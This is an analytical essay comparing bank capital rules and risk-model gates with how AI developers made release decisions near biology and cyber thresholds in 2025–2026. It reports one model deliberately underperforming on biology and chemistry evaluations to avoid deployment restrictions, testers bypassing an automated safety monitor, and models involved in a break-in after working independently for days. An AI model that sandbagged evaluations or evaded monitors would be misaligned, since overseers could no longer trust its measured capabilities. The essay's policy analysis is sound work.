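Luck plays a large part in which zone a model lands in. According to probabilities published by the Basel Committee, about 11% of accurate models end up in the amber or red zone, and 44% of inaccurate ones stay in the green zone. The Committee has an amber zone because of this uncertainty. Several small steps work better than one large one because the count is noisy. In the red zone, where the evidence against the model is strong, the supervisor must raise the multiplier to its maximum or may withdraw permission to use the model.

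The multiplier alone is probably too weak to remove the benefit of understating risk. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has a VaR about 12% too low, and its average multiplier rises by about 9%. If the understatement lowers the bank's risk measure by the same 12%, the bank still needs about 4% less capital than an honest one. Much of the incentive to be honest therefore has to come from the threat of losing permission to use the model.

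Some details of the test make it harder to manipulate. If a bank can't produce the day's result or its VaR, the day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing the data. The bank must also calculate what it would have lost if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. It counts exceptions separately for this hypothetical loss and for the actual one, and the larger total applies, so lucky trades during the day can't hide a bad forecast. A rule for AI evaluations could copy the rule on missing data by treating a missing or abandoned test as a failed one.

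Individual trading desks face an all-or-nothing gate. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1-in-100 level, or more than 30 at the 1-in-40 level, must use the regulators' risk weights for all its positions. The Basel Committee leaves a wide margin, so a desk whose losses exceed its VaR four times as often as they should would still meet the 12-exception limit about 80% of the time. Desks must also pass a test of whether their risk model tracks the profits and losses that their pricing systems produce. A desk that fails this test badly can't use its model again until it is back in the test's green zone and has met the exceptions limits over the past 12 months.

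### Surcharge bands and the end of December

Regulators require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. They score each of these banks on size, complexity, links to other financial firms and similar features, and sort the scores into bands. Under the method that usually determines the surcharge for American banks, each band is 100 points wide and adds half a percentage point to the required capital ratio. For a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving down one band reduces required capital by $7.5 billion, which saves about $525 million a year at the same 7-point gap.

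Most inputs to the score have been measured only on 31 December. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days and growing again in January, a practice called window dressing. Economists at the European Central Bank reported in 2019 that the largest banks reduce a range of activities at the end of the year. The reductions were larger at banks with more to gain and in business that is easy to wind down and restart. A year later, Federal Reserve economists found that big American banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, largely by reducing the face value of their derivatives contracts.

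Quiet business in late December and other levies that some countries charge on year-end balance sheets may also explain some of the shrinkage. The best reason to think that the surcharge explains part of it is that banks with more to gain shrank more. Banks can do this without reporting a false number, because the balance sheet on 31 December is accurate but not typical of the year. The temporary shrinkage may also leave customers short of funding at the turn of the year, since these banks supply short-term funding to much of the financial system.

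In July 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed narrowing the steps from half a point to a tenth of a point and averaging more of the inputs over the year. That proposal never took effect, but the pending capital package of March 2026 again includes narrower steps.

With narrower bands, the bank in the example would save $105 million a year by moving down one step, instead of $525 million. A bank five points above a cut-off would have much less reason to shrink. But there would be five times as many cut-offs, so a bank that is now 45 points from the nearest one might be five points from a new one. Averaged over all possible scores, each point would be worth exactly as much as before, so narrower bands would spread out the incentive to shrink and make luck matter less, without reducing the total incentive. Averaging over the year probably does more to stop window dressing, because a bank would have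 to stay smaller for months to get the same benefit.

### JPMorgan's new model in January 2012

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. From London, it also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, and it eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained the bank's emails and risk reports, and its 2013 report on the "whale trades" gives an unusually detailed record of what a bank did when a risk estimate exceeded a limit.

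The bank had set internal VaR limits of $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole firm. VaR here means the daily loss that the bank expected to exceed on 1 day in 20. In January 2012 the derivatives portfolio pushed the office over its limit, and from 16 to 19 January it also pushed the bank over the firm-wide limit.

A limit of this kind is a gate that senior managers can raise, so the office did not have to reduce its positions if they agreed to a higher limit. On 23 January the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the firm-wide limit to $140 million. Part of the justification was that the office would soon have a new VaR model, which would produce a much lower figure.

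The bank approved the new model on 30 January. The office's VaR that day was $66 million, down from $132 million on 27 January, with no comparable reduction in its positions. The breach was over, and the office had room to take on more risk. It kept building the portfolio in February and March.

The new model was badly made. A member of the office's staff ran it on spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. The bank's reviewers knew this and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it didn't. JPMorgan's investigation later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model used and so lowered the VaR.

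The bank said that the old model overstated the risk and that the new one was meant to be more accurate. Work on the new model had started in 2011, before the breach, so the office didn't invent it in January to escape the limit. But in emails, staff pressed for quick approval while the office was over the limit and discussed how far the new model would lower VaR. The bank also wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, and a lower VaR would help with that. The subcommittee concluded that the change let the office continue high-risk trading that the limit should have stopped.

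Both accounts can be true. People who sincerely believe a model is too cautious will look harder for its faults when it restricts them, and less hard for faults in its replacement. Nobody seems to have asked in January why a better model should halve the risk of a portfolio that was growing quickly. The spreadsheet error may have been an accident, but an error that overstated the risk would have left the office in breach, and someone would probably have found it within days.

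The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports that showed the breach and then the fall, but it didn't pursue them at the time. Investors had no chance to notice, because JPMorgan didn't mention the model change when it reported its first-quarter results on 13 April, three days after the portfolio lost about $415 million in a single day. It gave the office's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million, almost the same as in the previous quarter. On 10 May the bank announced that it had gone back to the old model, and it corrected the first-quarter average to $129 million.

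The investment office breached its risk limits, including VaR, more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the usual response was to raise the limit, ignore it or question the measurement. The limits failed partly because the people they were meant to restrain could change both the limits and the way risk was measured. In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay $920 million in penalties to American and British regulators.

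This is a single case, famous because the trades lost so much money, so it can't show how often banks change models to escape a limit. It also can't fully separate the effect of the limit from that of the capital charge, because a lower VaR helped with both. But the timing does point to the limit, since one change of method halved the estimate about ten days after the breach. That drop is easier to see than the underreporting at German banks, which took statistical analysis to find.

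### From pass or fail to a buffer

The Federal Reserve has replaced a gate with a graduated charge. From 2011, large American banks had to send it an annual plan for their dividends and share buybacks. The Fed estimated how each bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. If the estimate put the bank's capital below the minimum, the Fed could object to the plan and stop the bank from paying out more to shareholders. It could also object if it thought the bank's methods for measuring risk and planning capital were poor.

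The minimum capital ratio was 4.5%, so a bank could go ahead with its plan if its ratio would bottom out at 4.6% but not at 4.4%. The Fed softened this cut-off by letting each bank reduce its request once after seeing the preliminary results. In 2015, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley all did so and then passed. Banks could therefore start with an ambitious request and trim it just enough to pass, a form of bunching that involves no misreporting.

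The qualitative judgement was harder to plan for. In 2014 the Fed rejected Citigroup's plan for weaknesses in its planning, although the bank's capital stayed above the minimum in the test. The rejection was public and embarrassing, and it forced the bank's managers to spend time and money on risk measurement. Bankers complained that the standards were unclear and that the result surprised them. Failures became less common over time, and in 2018 only the American arm of Deutsche Bank received an objection.

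In March 2019 the Fed gave up the qualitative objection for most banks, on the grounds that their planning had improved. In March 2020 it replaced the quantitative one with a stress capital buffer, which took effect that October:

$$\text{buffer} = \max\left(2.5\%,\ \text{fall in capital ratio under stress} + \text{four quarters of planned dividends}\right)$$

If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and its dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. It must hold this on top of the 4.5% minimum and any surcharge for systemic importance. If the Fed's estimate of the fall were 0.1 points higher, the buffer would be 3.6%, and a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1 billion of capital. A small error in the estimate now has only a small effect on the capital required. A few sharp steps remain, because the limits on dividends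 and bonuses still tighten in stages inside the buffer.

The Fed mainly argued that the new rule combined two overlapping systems, the stress test and the ordinary capital requirements. Banks would know their requirement before they settled their dividends, and it would apply all year instead of at one annual decision. Any bank above the floor could also lower its buffer by reducing its risk. Under the old rule, a bank that was sure to pass gained nothing by reducing its risk.

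The Fed also made the test easier in some respects. The old version assumed that a bank would continue all its planned dividends and buybacks through more than two years of recession. The new one counts only a year of dividends and no buybacks. Governor Lael Brainard voted against the rule because she expected it to let large banks reduce their capital. The Fed estimated that requirements would rise for the largest and most complex banks and fall for the others. Because the Fed changed the strictness of the test at the same time as its form, it is hard to judge the change of form by itself.

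Ending the public pass-or-fail result removed a strong incentive for banks to fix poor risk management. Supervisors still assess banks' planning, but they do so mostly in confidence, and a poor assessment no longer blocks a dividend on a fixed day each year. The buffer can't replace that incentive, because it is based on projected losses rather than the quality of a bank's controls.

The floor has also made the system less graduated. In the first round, buffers ranged from 2.5% to 7.8%, but Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo were all at 2.5%, so a slightly safer loan book would not have lowered their buffers. The Fed also didn't trust the formula in an emergency. In June 2020, during the pandemic, it banned share buybacks by all the large banks for the next quarter and capped their dividends, whatever their individual results. It extended versions of these limits until the middle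 of 2021.

Without a pass mark, random variation in the test now directly changes a bank's capital requirement. Goldman Sachs's buffer was 6.6% in 2020, 5.5% in 2023, 6.2% in 2024 and 3.4% in 2025. Both the bank's business and the Fed's scenarios and models changed over that time. Banks can appeal, and the Fed cut Goldman's 2024 buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% and Morgan Stanley's 2025 buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years.

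The buffer differs from a risk self-assessment because the Fed calculates it with its own models, using data the banks supply. For years the Fed kept many of the models' details secret so that banks couldn't tailor their portfolios to them. In October 2025 it proposed publishing the models and asking for comments on the scenarios before each test. Governor Michael Barr voted against this and warned that it would weaken the test. A bank that knows the exact formula can look for assets whose risk the formula understates, even though it never supplies its own risk estimate. In February 2026 the Fed decided to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered comments on the models, so the 2026 stress test didn't change any bank's requirement.

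## AI release decisions near biology and cyber thresholds

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several decisions about models whose dangerous abilities were close to one of the developer's thresholds. In each case, the developer ran most of the tests, made the decision and chose what to publish.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below its weapons threshold to need only basic protections. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to give its next leading model the stronger ASL-3 protections, whether or not that model turned out to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and expected to need practice running them.

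Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025. In one test, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, and those using Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, so these averages are rough, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. But some outside testers also reported that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

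Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy required the stricter safeguards both for models that reached a threshold and for models it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one.

Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*) and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Nine months later, the protections were still in place and Anthropic was still unsure how much its models could help a novice.

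### ChatGPT agent and gains that add up

OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's High threshold for biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and the test results were mixed.

On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the PhD scientists' median of 42%. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, it beat the 63% threshold for the top fifth of PhD experts but not the 80% scored by the experts' consensus answers. On a virology test, it did no better than earlier models. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5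 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven outside experts were impressed by its knowledge but found errors that could delay a fairly experienced person by months.

OpenAI classified the agent as High anyway. It said that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of gains could take a model past it even if each gain looked minor by itself. This is a sensible rule, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before it can keep finding that nothing important has changed.

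The next month, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High for biology, again without definitive evidence. It has done the same for later models in the series, with the same safeguards.

### The zone of ambiguity and a trial with 153 novices

By February 2026, Anthropic was describing biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it. Anthropic kept its safeguards on, but found that it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act while it was uncertain about the risk.

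A better test puts beginners in a laboratory, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did in a randomized trial from June to August 2025. The trial assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and measured how many completed a core set of laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), and the difference is not statistically significant.

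The trial does not rule out a modest effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished the core set of tasks, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the completion rate less than a third of the time.

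The results suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI acted early rather than late in 2025, since models that did well on written tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. But the results can't show whether later models give novices more help. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last participant finished, and in that time OpenAI alone released GPT-5 and several successors. Anthropic, which supported a large laboratory trial, also reports that more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

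If a slow trial finds a large effect, the result comes too late to inform the release. If it finds nothing, the developer still can't assume that the next model is harmless. But a trial can show how test scores translate into practical help, which would make quick tests of later models easier to interpret. The two-day planning exercise with Opus 4 was fast enough to inform a release, but it measured something much further from the actual danger.

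### Non-novel and novel weapons

Anthropic's policy now sets a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. Anthropic has become less hesitant to treat a model as having reached the lower threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had likely crossed the lower threshold in spring 2026 but not the higher one. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September, also treats Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold. Because the safeguards are already running, Anthropic gives up little by assuming that a new model needs them.

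The harder judgements are now about novel weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic had revised the higher threshold in May, so the verdicts on the two Mythos models used different definitions.

Evidence at this level is even harder to get. Perhaps only a few hundred specialists in the world can do the work the threshold concerns, so a trial with 153 suitable participants would need a large share of them. Nobody can safely check whether a new weapon design would work, either. Anthropic has to rely on expert opinion and harmless substitute tasks, and both leave a lot of room for judgement.

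### The first High rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important software flaws. In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below this threshold but expected a model to cross it soon. GPT-5.2-Codex also stayed below it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity.

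GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to trigger all three tests that OpenAI uses as tripwires. The table compares it with its predecessor, using results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The last three rows come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (treated as High) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional hacking puzzles | about the same | about the same |
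| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and using flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its results were not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test meant to measure this. OpenAI ran 34 of its tasks three times each, so a gap of 3 percentage points between the models is about three attempts out of 102. If CVE-Bench determined the classification, chance could easily have put both models on the same side of the High threshold. The gap on the cyber range is larger and more convincing, although a model needed only one success in 16 tries to pass a scenario there.

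Irregular's results were weaker evidence of a jump. GPT-5.3-Codex clearly improved in only one of Irregular's three categories, and Irregular had tested the older model with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular benchmark of longer attacks. OpenAI said it couldn't be certain the model had reached High but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

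Paying customers could use the model immediately for ordinary programming. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, and required users to go through a vetting programme for riskier security work.

OpenAI also had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Its testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one layer, an automated monitor, and found six methods that got past it on every test prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI went ahead, reasoning that most attackers would struggle to find such methods and that other layers would catch some who did. That may be right, but OpenAI was again assessing itself, and it had an incentive to rate its safeguards generously after giving the model a High rating.

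A model can also make its own score too low. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it compares biology results with a threshold, so a model can't look safer by declining to answer, but deliberate wrong answers are much harder to correct for.

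### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards its policy required. The safeguards in question are meant to guard against a misaligned model acting deceptively or sabotaging research when a company uses it widely inside its own systems. If the group was right, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

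OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy. It said these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged the policy's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told followers the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

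OpenAI's interpretation makes sense as a safety rule, since a model that can't work alone for long has less chance to sabotage anything. The company also published its interpretation and had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months. But OpenAI concedes in its note that a reader could take the policy to require the safeguards regardless of autonomy. It explained the narrower meaning only on the day it released the first model to which the rule applied. By its own account, its monitoring reviewed actions only after they happened and was not an adequate safeguard against internal risks. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

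The critics therefore have the better case on the wording, though this doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. Like JPMorgan's new VaR model, the new reading appeared just as the old one would have become burdensome. OpenAI also cited uncertainty about cyber capability as a reason to apply safeguards, but considered it acceptable to omit them despite uncertainty about autonomy.

The argument restarted in July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

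### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and rated it High, but not Critical, for cybersecurity. The same month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did better in the cyber-range tests described earlier, but there were too few attempts to be sure that it was the stronger attacker.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that applied to Mythos Preview. An earlier version had listed cyberattacks as a possible threshold but put off defining it, and Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected partners, mainly to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 widely, with safeguards.

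So the company without a threshold restricted its model more, which shows that a threshold is not the only thing that makes a developer cautious. Anthropic may have been responding directly to what the model could do. But it could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its policy, and outsiders would have had no written commitment to cite against the release.

Even where OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a threshold, their ratings can be hard to compare. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

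### Four weeks from doubt to release

The break-in at Hugging Face also raised the question of whether OpenAI had already built a Critical model. OpenAI's policy commits it to halting further development of such a model until it has specified suitable safeguards. Several experts told Nolan in July that the incident seemed to meet the definition. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the exploits used in the break-in might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly.

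Two weeks later, OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra, a model that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company paused internal work on the model that didn't meet new security requirements and let the rest continue.

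The later evidence was stronger than in any of the other cases. Astra scored 100% on a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws. While attempting it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

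On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, four weeks after first raising the possibility that it was Critical. Because OpenAI announced the rating and the approval together, it never publicly considered Astra Critical and its safeguards inadequate at the same time. Acting on suspicion in August made this possible, and was probably safer than waiting for proof. The case also shows that reaching even OpenAI's highest threshold can delay a release by only a few weeks.

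Astra was the first model to get this rating, so OpenAI had not given it to the unreleased model from the July incident. Outsiders can't tell how close that judgement was.

### Who has to prove what

In most of these cases, the developer acted because it couldn't rule out that a model was above the threshold, not because it had shown that it was. The earlier gate model, with test noise of 5 points, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence before it accepts a conclusion.

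If a developer must prove that a model is above the threshold before adding safeguards, it adds them only when the measured score is at least 8.2 points above the threshold. It then fails to add them 89% of the time for a model that is truly 2 points above. If it must instead prove that a model is below the threshold before leaving safeguards out, it adds them unless the score is at least 8.2 points below, and it makes that error for the same model only 2% of the time. But it also adds unnecessary safeguards 36% of the time for a model that is truly 10 points below, which almost never happens under the first rule.

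The threshold is the same in both versions, so a regulator that set a precise threshold would also need to say who bears the burden of proof and how much evidence is enough. Otherwise the developer decides when it has ruled out that a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI, for example, was satisfied that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High based on results, some of which were very close to the next model's.

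Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a reason to test more, since better evidence is the only way to avoid the safeguards. This incentive may now be weak in biology, because Anthropic doesn't know of a quick test that could clear a capable model.

### Whether cheap safeguards explain the caution

The biology safeguards were a manageable burden for developers. Before launch, Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and to interfere with a narrow range of requests. It later described the cost of ASL-3 to the company as reasonable. OpenAI did most of the work when it first rated a model High, and later models could reuse it. The earlier margin formula predicts that a developer will be more cautious when a false alarm is less burdensome, so even a company that considered only its own interests could be expected to make these decisions.

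The companies were less strict with themselves when safeguards were expensive or not ready. OpenAI interpreted its misalignment rule narrowly when it lacked adequate internal safeguards. Anthropic concluded that some protections at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide, and it rewrote its policy before reaching those levels.

Other decisions fit this explanation less well. Anthropic presumably gave up a lot of revenue by limiting Mythos Preview, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI delayed Astra and added monitoring to all its external tool use, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a significant computing cost. These precautions were expensive, but a serious accident would be too, and Astra's delay followed a very public one. Affordability probably explains much of the early caution over biology, but not all the later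 decisions on cyber.

Publicity may have helped too. A developer that announces its model might be dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful, so a precautionary rating harms its reputation less than a failed safety inspection would harm that of most companies.

### Too few cases, chosen by the companies

Fewer than a dozen close calls in AI are well documented. They span different risks, tests and definitions, and are far too few to test for bunching.

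The known cases are also biased toward caution, because a company has good reasons to announce that it applied safeguards it might not have needed, and few to announce that it narrowly decided against them. Suppose developers decide half of all close calls cautiously, and the public hears about nine in ten of those but only one in ten of the others. If eight cases were known, there would be a 43% chance that all of them were cautious decisions.

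Outsiders can see some decisions to classify a model as below a threshold, such as those on Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2-Codex, but mainly because the company compared the model with one it treated more strictly. The companies explain these decisions only briefly, and outsiders cannot know whether different tests would have changed the result.

The developers that report the most close calls may be the ones that test the most, because a developer that measures little has few to report. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a controlled trial of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack, and listed none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu.

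## Anthropic's change from fixed triggers to risk reports

Anthropic gave up its strictest gate in February 2026. The person who led the change says the gate was putting pressure on the company's risk assessments. There are few such accounts from inside a company, and published release decisions don't show how the people making them felt about the consequences. Anthropic judged its models' ability to automate AI research both before and after the change, so the claim can be roughly tested.

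### What version 3.0 changed

Under the original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The first version had an escape clause only for an extreme emergency, but the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

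Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but moved some of the most demanding future ones, such as security against theft by state-backed hackers, into its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

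Anthropic added two kinds of document, the Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The goals include finding weaknesses in its own systems better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme do, and keeping central records of all critical AI development.

In its announcement, Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous thresholds, slow government action and higher-level safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. It acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure and defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose. A developer can therefore pass a gate by weakening the required safeguards, without changing its risk estimate or the threshold.

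### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a personal account the day it was released. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked fairly well for the biology safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025. Making the classifiers robust required help from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts Anthropic would have got as far without the policy. The target was ambitious but turned out to be achievable.

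Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds for biology and AI research within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once they did. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so much that the effect was similar. So declaring a threshold crossed could have badly damaged the company. He also expected the declaration to bring little public benefit, because Anthropic still couldn't convince others that the risk was high.

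He describes enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

The gate model from earlier gives a sense of how much the stakes had changed. One point of shading was worth $3.8 million to a developer just over the line when crossing cost $50 million. If crossing instead means a long pause that costs $10 billion, the same point is worth $760 million. (Both costs are illustrative.)

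Karnofsky's statement about the pressure is fairly credible, since it doesn't flatter his employer. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who also thinks the original approach distorted incentives and judgement. But Karnofsky was defending a replacement he had designed, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults.

His statement that no call was unreasonable is weaker evidence, because the bank studies suggest that bias can come from many small choices that each look defensible, and the people making them may not notice the bias. He also doesn't describe any specific judgement that the pressure nearly changed.

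Karnofsky expects it to be easier to be honest in a Risk Report because the conclusion has fewer consequences. Under the old policy, staff had to keep arguing that models were below a threshold or that the safeguards met the standard. In a Risk Report, they only have to describe the risk, and Anthropic may continue even if the risk is high. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz agrees that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they can't block anything, though he dislikes most of the new policy.

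### What Anthropic gave up

The threat of having to pause tempts a company to understate its risk, but it also gives the company a reason to prepare. Mowshowitz argues that public anger was what enforced the old commitments, and that Anthropic treated this anger as another reason to drop them. He also worries that a company with no commitment to pause won't maintain the practical ability to do so.

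Karnofsky replies that most of the old policy's force came from having a publicly declared goal that leaders supported. Missing such a goal is embarrassing and can hurt people's performance reviews. He compares the Roadmap to aiming for a personal record, which helps a runner more than aiming for a world record. He may be right, but the success with the biology safeguards doesn't settle it, because the staff building them had a declared goal and also worked under a policy that threatened delay. Nobody can tell how much each contributed.

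Many people had taken the threat seriously. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

GovAI was less troubled by the loss, partly because its researchers already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But if everyone at Anthropic had thought so, crossing a threshold would not have seemed so damaging. The pressure Karnofsky describes is therefore some evidence that the commitment had force, and that Anthropic lost something by dropping it.

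Another objection is that flexibility leaves room for motivated reasoning. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" that they have controlled a risk, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic would presumably judge its own argument. A company determined to release a model might have had to understate the risk under the old policy, whereas now it can report the risk accurately and then persuade itself that the benefits are larger. The new policy therefore gives outsiders better information but restrains the company less.

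Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but argues that AI changes so quickly that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong action.

Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and GovAI fears that some will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own without adding comparable transparency. Karnofsky thinks a company with little interest in safety would have dropped its commitment anyway once it became burdensome. OpenAI has since started to rewrite its framework, but it gave a different reason, so the rewrite provides little evidence about Anthropic's influence.

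GovAI's overall verdict is mixed. GovAI was rather negative at first but became more positive after studying the Roadmap and Risk Reports. It prefers Anthropic's open admission to the two alternatives it considers. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk competitors were already causing, even when they added a lot.

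That incentive hasn't disappeared. Anthropic can still justify a release partly by pointing to competitors, although this may require extra approvals.

GovAI also suggests that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would cost the company money, but the amount would be the same whatever its risk assessment concluded, so it would avoid the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

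### AI research under the old policy

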